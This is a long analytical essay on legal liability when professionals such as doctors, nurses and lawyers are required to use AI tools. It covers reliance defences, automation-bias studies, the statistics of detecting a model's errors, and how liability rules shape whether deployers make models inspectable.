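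Compulsion was a weak argument in these cases because the rule applied to the preparers. Their clients could have filed on paper, or asked to see the tax authority's notice accepting the electronic return. The Hayneses, a married couple, had a better argument. Their accountant submitted their return on the last day, the tax authority rejected it, and the couple said no notice of the rejection had arrived. In 2019 another appeals court sent their case back for fact-finding without deciding whether *Boyle* covers electronic filing.

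In *LH Bishop Electric Company v HMRC* (2013), a British tribunal held that compulsory online filing of VAT returns breached the human rights of people who could not comply because of age, disability or a remote location. The rules had made no proper exception for them. Being able to file on paper helped those taxpayers more than an excuse after the online tool failed, because they could still meet their deadlines.

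### Instructions from an employer

A professional whose employer orders her to use a tool usually remains responsible for her own conduct. Under Rule 5.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a junior lawyer must obey the ethical rules even when someone directs her to break them. The rule makes a limited exception if she follows a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty".

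Suppose a partner tells a junior lawyer to check 50 of an AI tool's 1,000 contract summaries and rely on the rest. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether 50 is enough, so the rule protects her from discipline if the partner's decision was reasonable. If the partner tells her to file a brief without looking up its citations, no lawyer could reasonably defend that instruction, and both of them are responsible. The rule governs only discipline, so it does not decide whether a client can sue for negligence.

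Accountants and engineers have duties to resist pressure to set aside their own judgment. The American Institute of CPAs forbids its members to subordinate their judgment to others. An accountant who thinks that her supervisor's position would materially misstate the accounts should raise her concern with him, then with more senior people, and consider resigning if they do nothing. The international code for accountants also warns against undue reliance on technology. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires an engineer to notify her employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules her judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property.

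These rules help most when a professional has a specific reason to disagree. An engineer can report that a program has left out a safety valve, but an accountant who cannot tell how a model valued a loan has little to report, and her supervisor can reply that nobody else knows either. She could still ask for the test results and, if the firm has none, record that.

The employer can also be liable. A hospital normally has to compensate patients for its employees' negligence, and some states also hold hospitals responsible for their own policies. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must adopt and enforce adequate rules to ensure good care. Under that rule, a patient harmed because nurses had to follow every sepsis alert could sue over the protocol even if each nurse had acted reasonably. However, the nurse would still have to answer personally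 to the licensing board.

### Conditions set by payers

Lois Wickline's surgeon asked California's health programme for the poor to pay for eight more days in hospital after an operation, and it approved four. Her doctors discharged her without asking again, and she later lost her leg. In *Wickline v. State* (1986), a California court held that the programme was not liable because the doctors had made the decision to discharge her. It said that a doctor who complies without protest cannot use the payer as a "liability scapegoat".

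The court added that a payer could be liable if defects in the design or operation of its cost controls led to bad medical decisions. Patients might use that reasoning against an insurer whose model recommended ending their care too soon. But in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal benefits law blocks such negligence claims by many people insured through an employer. Those patients may be able to sue only the doctor for an injury.

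In 2014, Congress passed a law under which Medicare would have paid for certain outpatient scans, such as CT or MRI, only if the doctor ordering them had checked approved software for guidance on when they are appropriate. The doctor could still have ordered a scan that the software advised against. Medicare never began withholding payment and abandoned the programme from 2024. A doctor under such a rule could blame the payer for requiring her to consult the software, but she would have to defend her own decision about whether to order a scan.

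### Dominant buyers that accept the risk

Fannie Mae, one of the two dominant buyers of American home loans, has taken on some of the risk that the checks it offers lenders are wrong. A lender that sells it a mortgage promises that the borrower's details are accurate, and Fannie Mae can make the lender buy back the loan if they are not. In 2013 Bank of America agreed to a settlement with Fannie Mae over such promises, worth about $10 billion in payments and repurchased loans.

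Since 2016, Fannie Mae has offered relief to lenders that use its validation service. The lender orders a report from an approved supplier, such as a company that holds payroll records, and Fannie Mae's underwriting software compares it with the loan application. If the software validates the borrower's income, Fannie Mae will not enforce the lender's promise about that income.

Suppose an application gives a borrower's income as $8,000 a month, the payroll report shows the same figure, and the software validates it. If the report turns out to be wrong and she earned $6,500, the lender does not have to buy back the loan for that reason. The relief does not cover a $900 monthly car payment that the lender failed to include. The lender must also complete the loan by a stated date and resolve any contradictory information it has, such as a letter showing that the borrower has just lost her job.

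Lenders may verify income in other ways, so the service is not strictly compulsory, but the arrangement would suit a compulsory tool. Fannie Mae bears the loss when a check it approved fails, which gives it a reason to test its suppliers. The lender remains responsible for other parts of the file and for any warnings it has. The lender's relief is a term of its contract with Fannie Mae, so it does not affect the borrower's rights.

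### The end of compulsory credit ratings

After the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators stopped compelling financial firms to rely on another kind of outside judgment, credit ratings. Before then, money market funds, for example, could buy only highly rated debt, and banks' investment rules also depended on ratings. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

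In 2010, Congress tried to make credit rating agencies accept more responsibility by repealing a rule that had let companies print ratings in a prospectus without the agencies' consent as experts. The rule had protected the agencies from investor lawsuits under Section 11. After the repeal, the agencies refused to consent, and sales of new bonds backed by loans stalled because other rules required their prospectuses to disclose ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission soon allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. A legislature that wants the developer of a compulsory AI model to accept an expert's liability could face the same refusal.

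Congress also ordered regulators to remove reliance on ratings from their rules. Under a 2012 rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a national bank must decide for itself whether a bond's issuer can meet its obligations. It may consult a rating but cannot rely on it alone. A bank that trusts a bad rating can no longer argue that the regulator chose its source, although a small bank may lack the staff to do much better.

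In 2009, American insurance regulators began using modelled loss estimates from the investment company PIMCO, instead of credit ratings, to decide how much capital insurers needed for residential mortgage securities. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found that the change to such models greatly reduced insurers' capital requirements. Insurers still depended on an outside judgment they had not chosen.

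### Should liability follow the mandate?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over. In her account, the operator absorbs blame to the benefit of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light there suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

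Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have watched the road, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and the car's software, which she could not have corrected. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

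The American Medical Association's policies, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), would move more of the liability to whoever imposes a tool. Under a 2019 policy, a person or organisation that mandates an AI system should bear all applicable liability when the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk of harm. Another policy would excuse physicians who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality and safety. The association also opposes making AI a condition of licensing or payment.

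The first policy covers fewer cases than it appears to. A prescriber can disregard a NarxCare score, so the duty to consult the database does not prevent her from protecting her patient. Melissa Beebe's hospital let her depart from its sepsis protocol with a physician's approval. If a physician would have answered within two minutes, she had a way to avoid harm. If nobody was available, the policy would make the hospital liable. Compensation would also depend on whether the patient could sue the mandating body. States are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent, so a legislature that moved liability from doctors to the state would have to waive that immunity or leave patients without compensation.

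Professionals might also stop checking if they were no longer liable for mistakes. The words "reason to know" in the second policy limit this danger, because they cover facts that a competent physician should have noticed as well as those she did notice. But it is unclear how much they cover. Bamboo Health's poor second test appears in a public 30-page document, and a patient's lawyer could argue that every doctor who uses the score should have read it. It would be more sensible to expect the state to have read it, since the state bought the software. The association also urges physicians to consider avoiding tools whose developers disclose too little. If secrecy alone gave a physician reason to know of a problem, she would lose her protection when she was required to use a closed tool.

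Fannie Mae's arrangement suggests a better way to divide responsibility. The body that requires the tool would be responsible for errors the professional could not detect, and the professional would be responsible for ignoring warning signs she could see and was free to act on. Adam Hart could see his patient's dialysis catheter, so he should not have been able to blame the alert if he had given the fluids without objecting. A hospital should be responsible for a model that misreads blood counts in leukaemia patients, unless it had told nurses about the problem and let them override the alert.

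Courts would often have to decide afterwards which kind of error had caused the harm. The mandating body can demand records and test results from the developer when it buys the tool, so it is fairer to make that body prove that the professional could have detected the error in the time she had, with the information on her screen. A warning that is obvious to an expert studying one case for a week may be very hard to notice on a night shift with 40 alerts.

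## Can a professional catch errors without inspecting the model?

Reliance defences generally end when a reasonable person would have noticed a problem. The user of a closed model can notice a problem in two ways. She may see that an output does not fit the case in front of her, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. Or she may track outcomes and find that the model is wrong more often than its developer promised. The second method requires far more cases than most professionals have.

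### How many cases must a user check?

Suppose a doctor compares 300 of a model's outputs with what later happened and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 cases right in a row:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

She can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If her hospital uses the model on 20,000 scans a year, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 200 wrong readings. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so 50 correct contract summaries could not rule out an error rate of about 6 per cent.

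It takes even more cases to show that a model breaks a promise. Suppose the developer claims an error rate of 2 per cent and the true rate is 4 per cent. The doctor wants a test with only a 5 per cent chance of condemning a model that really achieves 2 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of catching one that errs 4 per cent of the time. The standard approximation for the number of cases is:

*n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390*

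The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 per cent she chose. In 390 cases she should expect about 8 errors at the promised rate and 16 at the true rate. She would conclude that the model makes more errors than promised if she counted 13 or more, and she would miss the problem about one time in five.

She needs to know the right answer in all 390 cases. If she uses the model on ten scans a week and a later biopsy shows the right answer for two of them, she collects about 100 verified results a year. She would need almost four years to reach 390, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. A hospital with 40 such doctors would have enough results in five weeks, and a developer that received results from 100 such hospitals would have enough within a day.

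Her biopsies are also an unrepresentative sample. Doctors mostly order them when they suspect cancer or the model flags it, so she won't count a tumour that both missed unless the patient comes back ill.

Even a hospital may struggle to measure errors in a small group of patients. If 1 patient in 50 has leukaemia, the hospital needs about 19,500 verified cases to get 390 with leukaemia. Melissa Beebe had a good clinical reason to think the sepsis alert was wrong about her patient, but she could not have confirmed this by counting errors on her own ward.

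Under some professional guidance, small organisations are nevertheless expected to do this counting. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and finds that legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error rates, although nobody has given them adequate methods.

### When most alerts are false

A nurse might judge a model by how many of its alerts turn out to be false. But that share depends heavily on how common the condition is, as it did for the NarxCare score. Suppose a sepsis model flags 90 per cent of patients who have sepsis and 5 per cent of those who do not, and three hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients:

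| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67 per cent |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15 per cent |
| 10 | 9 | About 500 | 2 per cent |

The model performs equally well at all three hospitals. A nurse at the second one sees more than five false alerts for every correct one and may think the model is broken, although it is working as specified. The false alarm rate that Elven Mitchell described at Kaiser, roughly half of all alerts, could be a good result for a rare condition.

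She could also fail to notice a real fault. If an update reduced the share of sepsis patients the model catches from 90 to 60 per cent, about 11 of every 100 alerts at her hospital would be correct instead of 15. She could easily put that down to chance. The model would miss 30 more of every 100 sepsis patients, and she would receive no alert about any of them.

### How professionals respond to wrong advice

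Professionals who cannot count enough errors have to spot them one at a time, and some are much harder to spot than others. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but she has to read a real one to find that it does not support the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite real cases for points they do not support. Williams points out that omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing in a draft shows that an important case is missing. The lawyer can find the missing case only by redoing the research.

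*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that deliberately gave some physicians wrong advice. The 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. Because the second group's other three recommendations were sound, the wrong ones probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the difference in averages suggests.

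Physicians may also fail to learn from outcomes that contradict a model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an unfamiliar disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians saw each result immediately, but they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, yet 118 physicians rated it at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

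Following the labels deprived the physicians of evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about 3 of the 30 untreated for comparison. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, because the participants knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Practising clinicians usually know more, but they also wait longer for results.

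Other experiments give more reason to trust human checking. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. Dermatologists who were initially right kept their answer 85.6 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. But those who were initially wrong accepted the AI's correct answer only about 10 per cent of the time, and the advice raised overall accuracy by just 1 percentage point. The dermatologists seem to have avoided the AI's errors largely by ignoring its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though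 they trusted these less than the correct ones.

Experience gives some protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. A court that asks what a competent radiologist would have noticed should hesitate to condemn one for a mistake that very experienced colleagues made more than half the time.

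### Do explanations help?

Developers can show users reasons or sources for a model's answers without letting them inspect the model. In several experiments, this made people follow the model more often, whether or not it was right.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the assistant's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They also judged whether the citations supported the assistant's answer. When physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw one. These numbers are small, and the researchers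 did not assign supportive citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Trusting the citations was still a sensible policy. On the questions that three physicians rated, the assistant was right 92.9 per cent of the time when at least two of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. A physician who checked the sources and was misled would therefore have a good argument that she acted reasonably.

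An experiment on used-car prices shows how more information can persuade people without helping them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gave 240 lay participants an AI that combined an assessment of a car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some participants could also see the two separate assessments. These participants followed the AI more often when the assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions. Written explanations did improve accuracy, but mainly by leading people to agree more often with an AI that was usually right. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations gave no benefit beyond that of seeing the prediction alone.

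Visual explanations have not solved the problem either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays received an AI's verdict and a heatmap colouring the areas that influenced the verdict. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy by 9.6. That result does not separate the heatmap's effect from the verdict's, but *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

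Explanations sometimes help. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which they made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. An explanation is most likely to help if the user can verify it independently. For example, a nurse can check the blood count listed as the basis for a sepsis alert, but a fluent paragraph about elevated risk gives her nothing to check.

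### Are a model's errors foreseeable?

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that people injured by such errors will regularly lose negligence claims. Negligence law makes someone liable only if more care would have prevented the harm. Many decision tools look for patterns that humans cannot see, so a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from one has no principled basis for contradicting it and must accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith". If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, a court cannot call her careless for missing an error that no human could have detected, because that would impose strict liability, or liability without fault.

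Selbst excludes tools that copy human abilities, such as a car's vision system, because anyone can see whether the system has failed to detect a bus. Some of the best evidence that people can catch a model's errors comes from tools of this kind. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. The radiologists could look for the fracture themselves, but nobody can see a 25 per cent risk of sepsis by looking at a patient. Few hospitals can ask five specialists about each case, either.

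*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) takes a different view of legal work, treating AI falsehoods as a foreseeable engineering risk. Both views can be right, because a professional can know that some outputs will be wrong without knowing which ones. A lawyer who knows only that chatbots invent cases can still look up every citation, and she is careless if she doesn't. But a doctor who knows that 2 per cent of a model's predictions are wrong cannot tell which ones they are.

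A hospital can act on the general warning by measuring the error rate, restricting the model's use or refusing to buy it. Selbst therefore ties reasonableness to the decision to use AI. That moves the question of fault to whoever made the decision, often the hospital. But a patient harmed by the model could still recover nothing, because a hospital that adopted the model because it reduced deaths overall probably acted reasonably.

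Users may learn a tool's weaknesses over time, and courts could then expect them to act on that knowledge. Selbst notes that staff in Duke University's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis model after working with it. However, developers' secrecy and frequent model changes may prevent such experience from becoming a settled standard of care.

### Is tested performance enough?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a complete account of how it works, relying on trials that show it does. On the same reasoning, a hospital with good evidence that a model is accurate does not need to know how it reaches its answers. If an unexplained model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and an explained model is right for 900, choosing the explained model means 50 more wrong answers.

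Clinicians in the focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* recognised this dilemma, and some pointed out that human decisions are not always fully explainable either. Human oversight may also add less than the law assumes. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

The comparison with medicines is weaker when a model moves to new patients. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can depend on the local equipment, records and mix of patients. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports how well a model distinguished cancers that began in the lung from those that had spread there. Given one case of each kind, the model would rank them in the wrong order about 1 per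 cent of the time at the hospital that supplied the internal test, but about 10 and 13 per cent of the time at two others. It distinguished two types of lung cancer better in outside cases than in internal ones. A hospital therefore cannot assume that published results apply to its own patients, because the model may do better or worse on them.

An accurate model can become dangerous when it is put to a new use. Selbst recounts how the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals gave them emergency treatment and they probably sought help sooner. The prediction would have passed a test against past outcomes, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have denied those patients the treatment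 that kept them alive. The researchers found the problem because they had built the model so that people could see how it used each input.

Inspection would not catch every error of this kind. Doctors could see that the asthma result made no medical sense, but Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, they would not have known whether to believe it.

Performance tests are better than inspection for finding out how often a model fails, but inspection can reveal dangers that have not yet appeared in the results. A hospital can answer much of the objection about new patients by continuing to compare predictions with outcomes, as banks do when they validate vendors' models. Outsiders without the model or its results may be unable to tell how reliable the model is, as the attempt to reconstruct the NarxCare score showed. Regulators monitor medicines after approval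 by collecting reports of side effects from many doctors, because a single doctor sees too few patients to recognise a rare side effect. A single doctor likewise sees too few patients to recognise a model's rare errors.

### When everyone uses the same model

Professionals often catch one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Suppose two radiologists each miss 100 of 1,000 tumours. If their misses are independent, the second will find about 90 of the 100 tumours the first missed, leaving about 10 undetected. If both follow a model that misses 100 tumours, all 100 will go undetected.

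In the small study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did poorly on 7 of 30 cases and most radiologists were wrong on 6, but only one case was difficult for both. This suggests that if a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer, comparing the two readings could expose many of the errors in each.

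Using a shared model can make readings less independent. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. Some of that increase may have come from correct answers they would otherwise have missed. But a hospital cannot tell from agreement alone whether its radiologists reached the same conclusion separately or took it from the model.

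Comparisons between organisations also become less useful for catching errors when the organisations share a model. WorldCom's costs looked suspicious because its competitors calculated theirs separately. If every hospital in a region buys the same sepsis model, they may all miss the same patients, and none will look unusual beside the others.

Shared errors also affect the standard of care, because courts ask what a competent colleague would have done. If nearly every radiologist uses the model that missed a tumour, the patient's lawyer may struggle to find an expert who would have seen it. The defence can call an expert who uses the same model and honestly believes any competent radiologist would have missed the tumour too.

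## Do reliance defences encourage deployers to make systems inspectable?

A nurse sees too few patients to measure a model's error rate, and she has no say over what the developer reveals. Her hospital, the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use), has more patients and can bargain with the developer. It has a financial reason to pay for inspection only if it bears some of the cost of the model's errors, and a reliance defence affects who bears that cost.

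### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital group requires its staff to use a closed model in 10,000 decisions a year. Ten of them end in an error that nobody catches in time, and each error costs a patient $500,000, for a total of $5 million a year. For $1 million a year, the group could make the model inspectable by paying the developer for access and hiring people to test it. Inspection would prevent four of the ten errors, which would reduce the total cost to $4 million, with $1 million for inspection and $3 million for the remaining six errors.

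The table shows what the group itself would pay under five rules, assuming for now that injured patients recover their whole loss from anyone who is liable.

| Rule | Group's cost if the model stays closed | Group's cost if it makes the model inspectable | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone are liable and cannot refuse the tool | $0 | $1 million | Keep it closed |
| The law excuses staff and nobody else pays | $0 | $1 million | Keep it closed |
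| The law excuses staff and the group pays | $5 million | $4 million | Make it inspectable |
| The law protects the group if it publishes documents | $100,000 | $1.1 million | Publish documents and keep it closed |
| Staff are liable but may refuse the tool | $2 million | $1 million | Make it inspectable |

If staff alone are liable, inspection would save them $2 million a year, or an average of $2,000 each for a thousand staff. They could in theory fund it themselves by contributing $1,000 each. But each would do better by letting colleagues pay, so a union would probably need to organise the contributions. Hospitals normally have to pay for their employees' negligence, so making individuals alone liable best fits independent doctors who treat patients at the group's hospitals.

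Excusing the staff is fairer to them, but it moves the loss to patients and leaves the group's costs unchanged. It also removes the staff's financial reason to complain about the model. A court could produce this result unintentionally by finding that a nurse acted reasonably. The hospital would then not be vicariously liable for her conduct, and the patient would need a separate claim against it, such as one over its protocol.

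The group invests if it has to pay for the errors, as it might under the American Medical Association's policy on mandated tools. However, this rule can discourage useful models. Suppose staff would make 25 errors a year without the model, and the group is not liable for those. The model prevents 15 errors a year on balance, but the group would pay nothing if it abandoned the model. To avoid this, the law would have to make the group pay for its staff's unaided errors as well.

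For the document rule, the example assumes that the documents cost $100,000. The group would publish them at any cost below $4 million, the least it could pay without the protection, even if nobody read them. A nurse who learned from the documents that the model misreads leukaemia patients' blood counts might prevent an error, but that benefit would not affect the group's decision. The RISE bill in the US Congress would offer developers a similar bargain.

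Suppose staff have a right to refuse the model, which saves the group $2 million a year in staff time. It also makes their work easier, so they will accept up to $400 of expected liability each time they use it. The closed model exposes them to $500 per use and the inspectable one to $300, so they refuse the closed model, and the group spends $1 million on inspectability to keep its $2 million of savings. This works only if staff know roughly how often the model is wrong and can refuse without losing their jobs. If the law also excused them from liability, they would have no financial reason to refuse.

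Suppose inspection prevents only one error. Opening the model would then raise the total cost from $5 million to $5.5 million, so a group that pays for errors would keep it closed, which is the right decision on these figures. Staff allowed to refuse the tool would still face $450 per use and would reject it, so the group would have to drop the model or take on some of the liability. A group protected by documents would publish the same documents as before.

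Inspection here saves more than it costs only if it prevents more than two errors a year. A deployer that bears the losses from errors has a reason to find out whether inspection would prevent that many.

### Economic models of AI liability

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse a similar problem mathematically. In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and can buy an AI's recommendation first. The recommendation has a sound basis with probability *p* and is otherwise no better than a coin toss:

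*Chance that the recommendation is right = (1 + p) ÷ 2*

The expert can pay to check the recommendation, but a check catches only some unsound recommendations. The developer can pay to increase *p*. The expert also cares about her reputation, regardless of who is legally liable.

The results depend on whether buyers can see how accurate the AI is. If they cannot, and the expert is liable, she decides efficiently when to check it, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because it does not pay for errors and cannot charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because the developer pays for the harm.

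When their formulas are applied to the figures in one of their illustrations, a liable expert avoids the risky action if *p* is below about 14 per cent, checks favourable recommendations between 14 and 89 per cent, and trusts them above 89 per cent. An expert who is not liable never checks. If *p* starts at 50 per cent, a liable developer raises it to about 63 per cent. On balance, holding the expert liable works better when *p* starts between about 14 and 65 per cent, because her checks prevent so much harm. Above 65 per cent, holding the developer liable works better.

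If the expert buying an AI can see how accurate it is, holding her liable leads both her and the developer to make efficient choices. She will pay more for a more accurate AI because it reduces her expected liability, and the developer invests in accuracy to earn the higher price. This is a good argument for inspectability, though buyers would need trustworthy measurements of accuracy more than the code.

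The result assumes that the expert is free to refuse the product. A nurse whose hospital has already bought the model cannot reward the developer for improving it. The hospital can, but it has much less reason to do so if only the nurse is liable. De Chiara and colleagues also find that when nobody is liable, checking is poor and there is no investment in accuracy. A defence that excuses professionals without making anyone else responsible risks the same outcome.

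In their analysis, inspection also has a drawback, because better checking by users can replace some of the developer's own work to prevent unsound recommendations. If a liable developer expects users to catch 80 per cent of these recommendations, it gains only a fifth as much from preventing them as it would if users caught none.

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) make a legal argument comparing an "Oracle", which gives no explanations, with an "AI Colleague", which does. They argue that explainability affects how courts divide liability among the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer, and that it could reduce defensive medicine, meaning care that doctors provide mainly to avoid lawsuits. Their argument depends on clinicians being able to use explanations to find errors, which the experiments on doctors do not consistently show.

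### The knowledge trap

Injured patients often receive no compensation, contrary to the assumption in the invented example. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes that people harmed by an opaque system may be unable to show that it caused the harm, or may never realise that they were harmed. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found that plaintiffs struggle if they cannot identify a specific defect in the software, because showing that it made an error is not enough.

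Inspection can supply the missing evidence. If the hospital group tests its model and finds that false alarms are twice as common in leukaemia patients, a patient's lawyer may obtain the report. The finding is also a red flag, so the group can no longer claim that it relied on the model in good faith for those patients.

Looking for faults can cost an organisation more than ignoring them, a problem known as the knowledge trap. Suppose 20 per cent of injured patients recover their losses while the model is closed, and 80 per cent do once test reports exist. A group that pays for errors would spend $1 million a year on compensation if it kept the model closed. If it inspected the model, it would spend $1 million on inspection and $2.4 million on compensation. Its total bill would more than triple, even though four fewer patients would be injured.

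De Chiara and colleagues' analysis shows how a rule that seems to reward care can create the same problem. Under this rule, an expert who checks the AI's recommendation can pass liability to the developer, but not if her check found a fault. Consider a treatment so unlikely to cause harm that she would give it whatever the check showed. The most she would pay for a check is:

*Harm × chance that the harm occurs × chance that the check misses the fault*

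If the harm is $500,000 and its chance is 1 in 1,000, a check that catches 80 per cent of faults is worth $100 to her, while one that catches only 20 per cent is worth $400. She gains most from a check that would satisfy a court but find no faults.

Courts can limit the knowledge trap by asking what a deployer should have known. The managers in *Howard v. Shay* lost because they had not questioned a valuation that made no sense. But a closed model may show no obvious sign of a fault, and if no hospital tests its sepsis model on leukaemia patients, it is hard to prove that a reasonable hospital would have.

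A legal duty to test would help. If a deployer failed to run a reasonable test, courts could treat the deployer as though it knew what the test would have found. Another possible remedy is to keep test findings confidential if the deployer fixes the problem. The table applies both remedies to the invented hospital group.

| Rule | Group's cost if the model stays closed | Group's cost if it inspects the model |
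|---|---|---|
| Patients can use the test findings | $1 million | $3.4 million |
| Test findings stay confidential | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Courts treat an untested model as if the group had tested it | $4 million | $3.4 million |

Under the duty to test, 80 per cent of injured patients recover whether or not the group has tested the model, so inspection becomes the cheaper choice. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have had a similar effect by presuming, in some circumstances, that an AI system had caused the claimant's loss. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recommended that organisations using high-risk models avoid black-box models and publish explanations to reduce their risk of liability. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

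A duty to test has weaknesses too. If nobody performed the test, a court would have to work out what it would have shown. A small clinic might not have enough leukaemia patients to find the problem, and a large hospital might choose an easy test. Regulators or professional bodies could reduce these difficulties by specifying which groups of patients a test must cover and how many cases it needs.

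American law already protects some organisations that find and fix their own problems. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after her injury to prove negligence, although many courts still admit the investigation that led to the repair. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act goes further. If a lender voluntarily tests its own compliance, for example by sending people to pose as applicants, and corrects any likely violation, regulators and applicants generally cannot use the results against it. This privilege does not cover an analysis of the lender's existing loan files, so it would not protect much of a bank's testing of a credit model.

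In the invented example, confidentiality removes the penalty for inspecting the system but does not make inspection worthwhile, because too few patients recover damages. It also keeps evidence from injured patients. A duty to test combined with narrower protection seems better. A hospital that fixed a problem promptly could escape fines and punitive damages but would still have to compensate its patients. If it found the leukaemia problem in March and did nothing until September, it would lose that protection.

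### Contracts that limit what developers pay

A hospital that wants to inspect a model usually needs the developer's help, and the contract may give the developer little reason to provide it. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general. It reports that 88 per cent of the AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81 per cent for online software. Only 17 per cent of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

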